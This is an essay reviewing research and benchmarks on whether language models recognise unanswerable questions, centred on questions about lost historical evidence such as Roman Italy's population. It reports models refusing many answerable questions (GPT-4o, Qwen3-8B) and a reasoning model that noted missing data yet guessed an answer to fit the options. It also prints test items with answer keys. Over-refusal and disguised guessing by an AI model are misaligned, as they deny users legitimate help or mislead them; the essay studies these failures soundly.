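Users may dislike any reply that doesn't settle their question. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could have been due to chance.

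These results are stronger evidence against bare refusals than against the longer reply about Italy. The questions all had known answers, so the system could have given an answer each time it refused. The reasons it gave were also very short. A participant might read that the system had found conflicting information, but not what the conflict was.

General warnings don't do much good either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer of an AI system's answers without making their decisions more accurate. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice with various disclaimers. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and readers generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer came with it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites more encouraging studies,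 in which such phrases led users to check for themselves and well-judged uncertainty improved both trust and performance. The results may be mixed because a warning helps when it identifies which answer, or which part of one, to doubt.

Percentages can also mislead, because readers disagree about what they measure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Some interviewees took a confidence score as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. So "70% confident" is a poor way to report a lean towards the low count, and "most specialists prefer this reading" is harder to misunderstand.

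In the experiment, which used gardening, mathematical and medical questions, confidence labels and sources slightly affected how people judged an answer, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether it was correct. A user who asks for the population of Augustan Italy will not learn the true figure afterward, so a false impression from the first reading may never be corrected.

Marking uncertainty in finer detail is not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or word pieces, on the relations a reply asserts, and on the whole reply. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on relations made them click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking.

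Showing several answers from the same model can mislead people when the answers agree. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants saw ten replies to one prompt, and some took agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. If the number is conjectural, ten matching replies may only mean that the model learned one estimate well.

After a web search, a model can add links to its reply, but links can mislead too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people spot wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust when the sources gave weak support. Warren and colleagues found that people consider sources crucial but laborious to check, and cite earlier work in which users often didn't open the links. So the model should include the most important evidence in the reply itself,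 such as the census total and the undefined word "heads", and link each estimate to its original source, not to pages that copied it. If the model searched for the officials' instructions and found nothing, it should say so and name the places it searched.

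## Building a test from the historical record

When a model answers that nobody can know the population of Roman Italy, it may have weighed the evidence, or it may give the same answer for every ancient number it cannot recall. To find out which, a tester has to ask about both surviving and lost numbers. The questions should match in subject, wording and difficulty, and differ only in whether the record contains the answer. Otherwise a model could score well by calling every hard question unanswerable.

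Roman Italy provides a set of three:

| Question | Answer | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| What total did the Roman census of 28 BCE report? | 4,063,000 | Recorded and well known |
| What total did the Roman census of 115/4 BCE report? | 394,336 | Recorded and obscure |
| How many slaves lived in Italy in 28 BCE? | No count survives; modern guesses run from about 1 to 4 million | Not recorded |

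Augustus gives the census total for 28 BCE in the *Res Gestae*, and most accounts of Roman population repeat it. The total for 115/4 BCE is harder to find because Livy's books on those years are lost, and the ancient summary translated in *Livy, Periochae 61-65* reduces a whole book to a few short entries.

The census questions are about the total the census reported, because historians still dispute how many citizens there were. It also helps to avoid totals that have several versions. A table published by California State University, Northridge lists three figures for 47 CE that differ by almost a million. Some historians have altered Livy's totals for 209 and 194 BCE, though Frank argued in *Roman Census Statistics* that they had no right to.

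Even for the 115/4 BCE total, the grader should require the exact number. The total for 125/4 BCE, 394,736, differs from it by only one digit, so "about 394,000" would be correct for both years.

### What each pattern of replies would show

| Census of 28 BCE | Census of 115/4 BCE | Slaves in Italy | What the replies suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,063,000 | "I don't know, but sources report a total" | "No count survives" | The model can tell its own ignorance from lost evidence |
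| 4,063,000 | 394,336 | "No count survives" | Perhaps the same, but nothing here tested its ignorance |
| 4,063,000 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | The model notices that it cannot answer, but not why |
| 4,063,000 | "No total survives" | "No count survives" | The model mistakes its own ignorance for a gap in the record |
| 4,063,000 | "I don't know" | "2 million" | The model repeats a conjectural number as fact |
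| 4,063,000 | A wrong number | "2 million" | The model guesses |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | The model declines too readily or knows little about Rome |

If a tester records only whether the model answered, "I don't know" and "no total survives" get the same score, even though a total does survive from 115/4 BCE. The tester also has to score the reason the model gives.

A knowledgeable model may know both census totals, in which case the triplet contains no example of model ignorance. Researchers therefore have to match difficulty separately for each model. One way is to ask the model a large pool of questions whose answers are on record, repeating each several times, and keep the ones it misses. Its replies to those questions can then be compared with its replies to questions about lost numbers.

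One triplet proves little. Suppose a model can answer neither the obscure question nor the lost one, and picks "I don't know" or "no record survives" with equal probability each time. It will give the right reason for both questions a quarter of the time. With ten triplets, it would get both right in seven or more only about 0.35% of the time.

The tester should also report how often the model says "no record survives" when one does. Suppose a model says this for 90% of the lost numbers and 80% of the obscure recorded ones. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so a user learns almost nothing from it about whether a record survives. If the model said it for only 10% of the recorded ones, the ratio would be 9.

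In a second round, the tester can supply the sources. Given the full list of census totals, the model should now answer 394,336 for 115/4 BCE and still report that nobody counted the slaves.

### HiST-LLM and the missing "unknown" code

Coders for the Seshat database mark some values as unknown, and these could supply questions that the evidence cannot answer. In 2024 Hauser and colleagues built the HiST-LLM benchmark from about 36,000 Seshat data points covering more than 600 past societies, but none of the values they used were unknowns. Each question asks whether a trait, such as professional military officers, was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given society and period. They tested seven models in August 2024. The prompt told each model that it was a history expert, showed it four worked examples and asked for brief reasoning before the answer.

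They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four categories. "Present" was the right answer 47% of the time, so a model that always chose it would have an ordinary accuracy of 47% but a balanced accuracy of 25%, the same as chance.

| Model | Four choices | Present or absent only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% |
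| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 39.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |

(One sentence in the paper gives a range of 37.3% to 43.8% for the four-choice test, but the abstract agrees with the table.)

The models did poorly even with only two choices, so they had trouble with more than telling direct evidence from inference. The prompt may also have lowered their scores. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the general instructions assign the letter B to "absent", while the questions and worked examples assign B to "inferred present" and D to "absent". A model that followed the general instructions would have lost points for right answers.

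None of these scores shows whether a model can recognise lost evidence, because no answer option covered that case and the prompt added, "Even if you are unsure always provide an answer". The results by period also don't show that models cope well with thin evidence. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on societies of 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those since 1500 CE, but the early questions are only those that coders managed to answer, and some are easy. One worked example asks whether people wrote fiction between 7800 and 7200 BCE, thousands of years before writing was invented.

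Results for newer models are hard to find. *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, an article from Complexity Science Hub, the institute behind the benchmark, mentions plans to test models such as OpenAI's o3. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a database entry with the replies to each question, lists only the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI in the sciences, found that nobody had systematically used historical tasks to test dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

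The 46% therefore describes models in 2024 and is not a guide to current ones. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers from the Polish school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. School exams are easier than Seshat's questions, and every exam question had an official marking scheme, so these scores also do not measure whether the models can recognise a gap in the record.

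### Names from the Mongol world

A newer benchmark does let models decline to answer. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can tell if two names in sources about the Mongol world belong to the same person. Spelling is a poor guide, because one ruler's name can look quite different in two scripts, and two women in the sources share the name Oghul Qaimish. Models can answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" counts as abstention.

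The benchmark has 396 pairs of names drawn from 84 people whose identities are established, and 316 of the pairs form the final test. For 108 of those, Chen and Zhang wrote short descriptions from the sources, with details such as dates, relatives and offices. They ran these pairs both with and without the descriptions.

| System | Abstained on 316 pairs, names only | Right when it answered, names only | Abstained on 108 pairs with descriptions | Right on all 108 pairs with descriptions |
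|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.6% | 96.5% | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.0% | 100% | 1 | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.9% | 100% | 1 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.2% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 67.1% | 0 | 88.0% |

Luna and Sol got perfect scores in the names-only test, but Luna answered only 19 questions and Sol only 13. The four commercial systems mostly declined to answer when they had only names, then answered almost everything correctly when they also had descriptions. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, answered every question in both tests. With both names and descriptions, it made 13 mistakes, each time treating two different people as one. It had correctly separated ten of those pairs when given the descriptions without the names, so similar names seem to have misled it.

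This is good evidence that some models respond to how much evidence they have. But all 316 pairs have established answers, so none of the abstentions involves a question whose evidence has been lost. An answer of "ambiguous" can also mean either "I don't know who these people are" or "names alone cannot settle this", and the score does not separate the two.

Chen and Zhang set aside ten more pairs that scholars have not resolved. All five systems chose "ambiguous" for all ten. However, the instructions stated that experts had not resolved these cases and that the systems did not have to choose "same" or "different". Chen and Zhang therefore call the result a "sanity check" on the format and warn that it does not show that the models discovered the uncertainty themselves. Qwen3-8B abstained on all ten unresolved pairs but on none of the 316 ordinary ones, so the hint probably explains its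 abstentions.

Telling a model that its evidence is bad does not always make it abstain, though. In another part of the experiment, the instructions explained that the descriptions belonged to other people. The three GPT-5.6 systems abstained on roughly 78% to 96% of those pairs. Gemini 3.7 Flash still chose "same" or "different" on more than 93%, and its answers were no more accurate than chance.

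A fair test would give models neutral evidence about the unresolved pairs without saying that the pairs are unresolved. Chen and Zhang propose this but have not yet been able to do it, because scholars openly discuss the doubt in their notes on those cases, which would have revealed the answer.

Like the Polish and Mongol benchmarks, three other history benchmarks from 2026 do not score whether a model recognises, without a hint, that evidence has been lost. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's replies fit the period they are meant to represent, in English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) compares factual and revisionist accounts of contested events. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests research skills with questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, but excludes questions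 too contested to grade consistently.

### Who certifies a label, and for how long

A single citation can show that a number was recorded, but Seshat's rules for "unknown" require a specialist to confirm that no record survives. HiST-LLM had a milder version of this problem. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of its 36,000 data points, and supervised graduate assistants had coded the other 22,000. Hauser and colleagues expect expert review to change less than 5% of the data. If that rate holds for the 22,000 unreviewed points, fewer than about 1,100 of them are wrong.

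Some of the worked examples also show how small the difference between two labels can be. Risk of death in Akkadian rituals is labeled "absent" because a "detailed" source does not mention it, while fasting in a ritual in Tokugawa Japan is labeled "inferred absent" because accounts of the ritual do not mention it.

Gao and colleagues used a stricter procedure. Six historians wrote 100 questions each, at least one other historian reviewed every question, and a senior historian settled disagreements. Two senior historians then checked all the questions again. A random 5% was reviewed once more, and any error triggered a complete recheck. Only 400 questions remained.

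Discarding highly contested questions makes grading easier, but it removes many of the questions needed for this test. Gao and colleagues still kept some unsettled issues and listed the competing views in the reference answers. Historians also wrote a checklist for each question, and 97 of the 10,891 checklist items reward a model for bringing different viewpoints together. A checklist would also suit the question about Italy's slaves. It could give points for saying that no count survives, giving a reasonable range and explaining why the guesses differ, and deduct points for presenting one guess as a fact.

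Experts may disagree about a test item. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are, asks several experts about each case and uses a statistical model to correct for differences between them. This works for ratings, where a value between two opinions makes sense, but averaging estimates of Italy's population would produce a number nobody defends. It is better to ask each expert what their estimate is and whether surviving evidence could settle the matter. Two historians can give very different estimates and still agree that the evidence cannot show which is right. If they also disagree about whether the evidence could settle it, the tester can record the disagreement and keep the item out of the main score.

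Using several models in place of experts is risky. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor* notes that models trained on overlapping text can give the same answer because they share a bias. Five models whose training data lacks the census total for 115/4 BCE might all label it as lost.

Labels can also become outdated. If a test written in 2025 had labeled the contents of the 1809 letter to Napoleon's general unknown, that label would have become wrong once Church decoded the letter. From then on, a model's failure to say what the letter contains would be model ignorance, and scoring against the old label would count a correct reading as a hallucination. Each item should therefore include the date it was last checked, the checker's name and a note of what discovery would overturn the label. Anyone publishing scores should state which version of the labels they used, so that readers don't mistake a change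 in the labels for a change in the model.

### Keeping the answer out of the question

The triplet's wording is a weakness because both census questions have recorded answers and the slave question does not, so a model could learn to reply "no count survives" whenever it sees the word "slaves". Asking how many slaves the census of 28 BCE counted would make the wording match, but nothing suggests that the census counted slaves, so the question would be defective.

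The solution is to put each topic on both sides:

| Topic | Recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Census totals | Rome, 115/4 BCE: 394,336 | Rome, 97 BCE: no total survives |
| Numbers of slaves | Athens, late fourth century BCE: 400,000 | Italy, 28 BCE: no count survives |

Rome had censors in 97 BCE, but CSUN's table gives no census total between 115/4 and 86/5 BCE. The Athenian number comes from the ancient writer Athenaeus. Few historians believe it, but the question would ask only what Athenaeus reports. A model that uses only the topic to judge whether a question can be answered gets half the items wrong.

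Less obvious clues can survive this. In an early version of the Mongol benchmark, Chen and Zhang reused one description for all of a person's names, so repeated text revealed that two names belonged together. They discarded that version and wrote separate descriptions from separate sources. Even in the final version, a program that only measured how many words two descriptions shared got 76.9% of the pairs right, so a model that scored 80% would have shown little. For a test of lost evidence, the equivalent check is to train a simple program on the wording of the questions alone and see whether it can predict which numbers are lost. If it can, the questions need rewriting.

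The answers can also leak into a model's training data. The Polish exam papers and their marking schemes are online, so Trzoss and colleagues cannot rule out that models had seen them. Scores varied only modestly between the three years, which is weak evidence that the models had not. Hauser and colleagues used services that kept their questions from AI companies during the test, but they then published the dataset, so later models may have trained on it.

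Leakage is a particular problem for questions about lost numbers because the correct answers are so similar. A model that had seen a few hundred labels could learn to repeat "no count survives" without judging the evidence. Keeping some questions private helps. Testers can also add an invented document to the prompt, such as a tax register that lists 1,240,000 slaves in Italy in 28 BCE, and ask what the answer would be if it were genuine. A model that still says no count survives has memorised the label.

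## What tests of unanswerable questions have found

Many tests outside the field of history measure how often models abstain on unanswerable questions and, in a few cases, whether they give the right reason. Most of the questions lack a needed fact, rest on a false premise, are about the future or require an opinion, so the results apply only partly to questions like how many people lived in Roman Italy.

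### From missing passages to unknown answers

SQuAD 2.0, an early large test, included questions that a given paragraph does not answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid people online to write 53,775 of these questions, and each paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling, but doesn't name the treaty. Asked for the treaty's name, a system might wrongly answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". On a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, the best system scored 66.3 out of 100, while people scored 89.5 and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

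In these tests, "unanswerable" means only that the accompanying paragraph doesn't contain the answer. For example, one question is who discovered the bacterium *Y. pestis*. Its paragraph attributes the Black Death to the bacterium but doesn't name the discoverer, though any encyclopedia would. In a hand check of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 could be answered from their paragraphs.

Later researchers began to separate the reasons a question can be unanswerable. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) pointed out that earlier work had treated all unanswerable questions alike, although a system might need to handle a vague question differently from one the document doesn't cover. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages and distinguished failures to find an article containing the answer from invalid questions, such as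 those with a false premise.

Two datasets from 2023 contain questions that no document was expected to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes SelfAware, which has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 similar questions that Wikipedia can answer. The unanswerable questions were selected from 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora, and three annotators all judged them unanswerable. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes Known-Unknown Questions, for which paid online workers wrote 3,437 questions without known answers and explained why each answer was unknown.

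| Dataset | Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would rather visit space or the deep sea |
| SelfAware | No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| SelfAware | Philosophical | 23% | How a god could come from nothing |
| SelfAware | Imagination | 15% | The fastest form of transport in 2050 |
| SelfAware | Too many variables | 10% | How long money lasts if someone spends 3 or 5 dollars a week |
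| Known-Unknown | Controversial | 19.7% | How to describe happiness |
| Known-Unknown | Future unknown | 19.2% | The best-performing stock in 10 years |
| Known-Unknown | Ambiguous | 16.8% | The exact weight of a watermelon |
| Known-Unknown | Counterfactual | 16.5% | What would have happened if the US had lost its war of independence |
| Known-Unknown | False assumption | 15.1% | Who would host the next Olympics if Detroit had not been chosen |
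| Known-Unknown | Unsolved problem | 12.7% | Whether one physical theory can explain everything |

(The SelfAware shares come from a hand check of 100 questions.)

Both groups detected uncertainty by comparing each reply with a list of typical phrases. They reported F1, a score that is high only if a model expresses uncertainty about most of the unanswerable questions and few of the answerable ones. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on SelfAware and 76.2% on Known-Unknown Questions. Two human volunteers averaged 84.9% on SelfAware, but the volunteers and GPT-4 were each given only 100 questions, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

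This scoring also penalises a model for replying "I don't know" to an answerable question it would otherwise get wrong. GPT-4 answered only about 43% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, but replying "I don't know" to any of the others would have counted as an error.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets into one test of more than 35,000 questions and ran 20 models on it. Most of the datasets already existed, including SQuAD 2.0 and Known-Unknown Questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made three more by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six types:

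| Type | Example | Llama 3.1 8B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Stale: the answer may have changed since training | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| Subjective | The most innovative living inventor | 73% |
| Underspecified context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text doesn't say | 69% |
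| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53% |

The last column gives recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is the only one for which Kirichenko and colleagues print exact figures by type. They found that leading models generally handled questions with unknown answers but struggled with the other types. Recall was nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, which has only 23 unanswerable questions according to Yin and colleagues, but close to zero on MediQ, which poses medical questions without the patient's details.

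Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample of about 150 replies. However, its instructions included the label showing whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced its judgments. It also counted any sufficiently explicit caveat as abstention, so the poor reply of 8.85 million for Roman Italy might count as an abstention because of its general warning.

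| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 trained to reason) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 trained to reason) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1, OpenAI's reasoning model | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |

Model size made little difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the smallest but abstained only slightly more often. Training for reasoning lowered recall by 28 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 and by 20 in Llama 3.3, even though both models became more accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average of these two drops, 24%, in their summary.

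In one example, s1.1 had to work out how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall when it was 3 metres above the ground, but the context giving the ladder's length and speed had been deleted. The model wrote several times in its reasoning that the length was missing. It then tried likely lengths, looked for one that fitted the multiple-choice options, and chose 6√2 metres per second. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty from both reasoning models.

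The evidence does not show that reasoning always harms abstention. OpenAI's o1 scored only 3 points below GPT-4o, and increasing its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. In Tülu 3, a series of models released at successive stages of training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points. The test may also have pushed the two worst models towards definite answers, because Kirichenko and colleagues limited those models' reasoning to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then inserted "Final Answer" to make them conclude.

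Models also abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, and they abstained needlessly only a little more often. A fair comparison of models therefore requires giving them all the same instructions.

### Is the fault in the question or the model?

AbstentionBench gives a model credit for abstaining, whatever reason it gives. UA-Bench, which Ren and colleagues built around their distinction between data uncertainty and model uncertainty, also scores the reason. For each question, the model must either answer or choose one of two labels, which mean roughly "this question has no single answer" and "it has one, but I can't reliably find it".

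The benchmark has over 3,500 questions. The answerable ones are olympiad maths problems and factual questions that would normally require a search but that models had to answer from memory. The unanswerable ones come from SelfAware and from maths problems with a missing condition. No question is labelled "model uncertainty" in advance, because that label is correct only when the tested model fails to answer an answerable question.

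Ren and colleagues calculate a separate F1 score for each label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces these results:

| Questions | Says the question is at fault | Says its own ability is at fault | Gives an answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Answerable, but the model failed | 60 | 80 | 60 | 200 |

For each label, let r be the share of questions that deserve it and get it, and let f be the share of the other group that get it wrongly. Precision measures how trustworthy the label is, and F1 combines it with r:

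precision = r / (r + f)

F1 = 2 × precision × r / (precision + r) = 2r / (1 + r + f)

The model correctly labels 70% of the unanswerable questions as flawed, but wrongly gives the same label to 30% of the answerable questions it failed, so its score for identifying flawed questions is 1.4 / 2.0 = 70%. It correctly attributes 40% of the questions it failed to its own limits, but wrongly does the same for 10% of the unanswerable questions, so its score for identifying its own limits is 0.8 / 1.5 = 53%.

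Ren and colleagues use shares because the two groups can differ greatly in size. In the example, 700 of the 760 uses of "the question is at fault" are correct, so raw counts would give a precision of 92%. That figure is high only because the example has five times as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones. With shares, the precision is 70%.

The formula also provides a useful baseline. A model that said every question was at fault would have r = 1 and f = 1, and would score 2/3, or 66.7%, for flawed questions without telling anything apart. Some of the actual scores are not far above that:

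| Model | Flawed questions, factual tasks | Own limits, factual tasks | Flawed questions, maths | Own limits, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 66.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 29.0% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8% | 48.9% | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 73.2% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9% | 40.5% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

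Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 18 models on factual tasks, with 32.3% correct, but knowing more did not make it better at recognising gaps in its knowledge. On those tasks, it scored 29.0% for recognising its own knowledge gaps and 72.0% for recognising flawed questions.

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B solved 80% of the answerable maths problems, slightly more than the standard version. But it scored 0.0% for recognising its own limits, compared with 84.8% for the standard version, so it almost never gave the correct label when it failed to solve a problem. The score does not show whether it gave wrong answers or labelled the problems faulty instead. Ren and colleagues suggest that heavy training on reasoning leads models to treat every problem as solvable.

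This problem seems to be worse in maths than in factual questions. Ren and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking. In maths, the average of the two F1 scores was lower with thinking at all five sizes. On factual tasks it was higher at four of the five, although one gain was less than a point. Factual tasks are closer to historical questions, so the maths results are a poor reason to turn thinking off for questions about Roman Italy.

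Ren and colleagues also read through models' errors and found two common kinds of misattribution. In one, a model treated a flaw in the question as its own limitation. For example, one problem was to find how many pounds of chocolate Marissa and Ruiz made together in 12 hours, given her rate relative to his but neither person's actual rate. Models used algebraic symbols for the missing values, failed to solve for them, and concluded that the problem was beyond their ability.

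Models also made the opposite error, treating a question as flawed when they just couldn't answer it. One question was which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The answer can be found in the page's edit history, but models that couldn't answer often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". A model would make a similar mistake by answering that no Roman census total survives for 115/4 BCE, when one does.

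Models were no less accurate when asked why they were uncertain than when only allowed to say "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, the two models examined also abstained about equally often under either instruction, so testers can ask for the reason without much affecting which questions a model tries to answer. Ren and colleagues trained two small models to better identify why they were uncertain, and their scores rose without a loss of accuracy.

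### Recognising the particular defect

Two labels may be too few to choose the best next step. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested over 30 models on six kinds of defect. The researchers took questions that a supplied text answers and had language models edit the question or the text to introduce one defect: an ambiguity, a contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion or prediction. Some edits were so mild that the tested model should still have answered.

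When the edit called for a refusal, a model had to refuse and name the defect. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones in the single-document test. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusals by less than a percentage point.

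Models too often gave "missing information" as the reason a question couldn't be answered. In one type of question, the text has relevant numbers at the wrong level of detail. For example, the user asks for a city's average income, but the text gives only two people's salaries. With one document, models on average identified this defect 8% of the time and reported missing information 82% of the time. The census of 28 BCE has a similar mismatch, because it gives a number of citizens and the user wants the number of inhabitants.

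Models recognised contradictions 83% of the time on average when given one document, but only 42% of the time when given several, and in 44% of those multi-document cases they gave an answer anyway. A model that searches for the population of Roman Italy will often find this kind of contradiction, with one page giving 6 million and another 15 million. But Muhamed and colleagues wrote their contradictions into the texts deliberately, and disagreements between real sources may be easier or harder to notice.

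### Questions made from facts or templates

Other researchers generate unanswerable questions automatically, which makes it easier to control what a model needs to know. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) combined facts from the public database Wikidata to make 6,985 questions with conditions that nothing satisfies, and the same number of answerable ones. One of the unanswerable questions asks who edited the *Enneads*, a work of ancient philosophy, and also acted in *The Sixth Sense*. In English, GPT-4 refused 85.7% of the unanswerable questions and 22.4% of the answerable ones, a gap of 63 percentage points. In Chinese, the gap was 35 points.

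Tan and colleagues also checked whether models knew the separate facts needed to see the problem. GPT-4 passed 82% of these checks, so a lack of knowledge explains only some of its failures. Their measure of "knowledge-aware refusal" divides the gap in refusal rates by the share of checks passed, and then converts the result to a score between 0 and 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / share of checks passed))

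GPT-4 scored 68%, close to the 73% that a model with perfect knowledge and perfect refusals would score. A model that refused both kinds of question equally often would score 50%. Giving Llama 3 the relevant facts and a way to combine them increased its gap in English from 21 to 75 points. For many of these questions, then, the model needs help retrieving and comparing facts rather than more caution.

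In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 unanswerable questions from templates and mixed them with 960 answerable ones. Of the unanswerable questions, 96 use invented names, 84 ask about an unsupported connection between plausible things, and 60 omit something needed for a unique answer. The researchers call these 60 "underdetermined", but they are unanswerable because the question is incomplete, not because the surviving evidence is insufficient. They tested nine models with up to 24 billion parameters.

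| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5% | 5.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 93.9% | 3.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.3% | 0.1% | 41.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored highest on the unanswerable questions, but it also declined over a third of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B rarely abstained needlessly, but when it did respond, it was right little more than half the time. A low rate of needless abstention therefore doesn't show that a model can detect when it is guessing. A better check is whether the model abstains most often on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

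The wording of these questions also often reveals which ones are unanswerable. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program on the words and letter patterns in a separate set of questions, without the answers. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question from the test, it would pick out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. The clues included words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival". A model could score well by using the same patterns, so these results are weak evidence that it recognises the limits of what anyone knows.

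### How many questions concern lost evidence?

Very few of the questions in these tests seem to be about evidence that once existed and is now gone. The categories give an upper limit for each dataset:

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions | Most that could concern lost evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53,775 | None by design |
| SelfAware | 1,032 | About 260, under "no scientific consensus" |
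| Known-Unknown Questions | 3,437 | 437, under "unsolved problem" |
| UAQFact | 6,985 | None by design |
| Know2Guess | 240 | None by design |

The true numbers are probably much lower. Amayuelas and colleagues mention history in their description of unsolved problems, but their example is about physics. SelfAware's example of missing scientific consensus is about alien life, which is an open question because astronomers are still looking. Reading those 437 items, which are public, would settle the matter for Known-Unknown Questions.

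RefusalBench has no questions about lost evidence, because its defects are edits to a supplied text. In the unanswerable half of UA-Bench, only the questions from SelfAware could be about lost evidence, because the rest are maths problems. In AbstentionBench, such questions fit most naturally under the "answer unknown" type, which covers only 5 of the test's 30 parts. One of those five consists of questions about the future, and another of requests that a text-only model can't carry out, such as translating an audio file. Llama 3.1 8B's recall of 79% on this type could therefore be high even if the model never recognised lost evidence.

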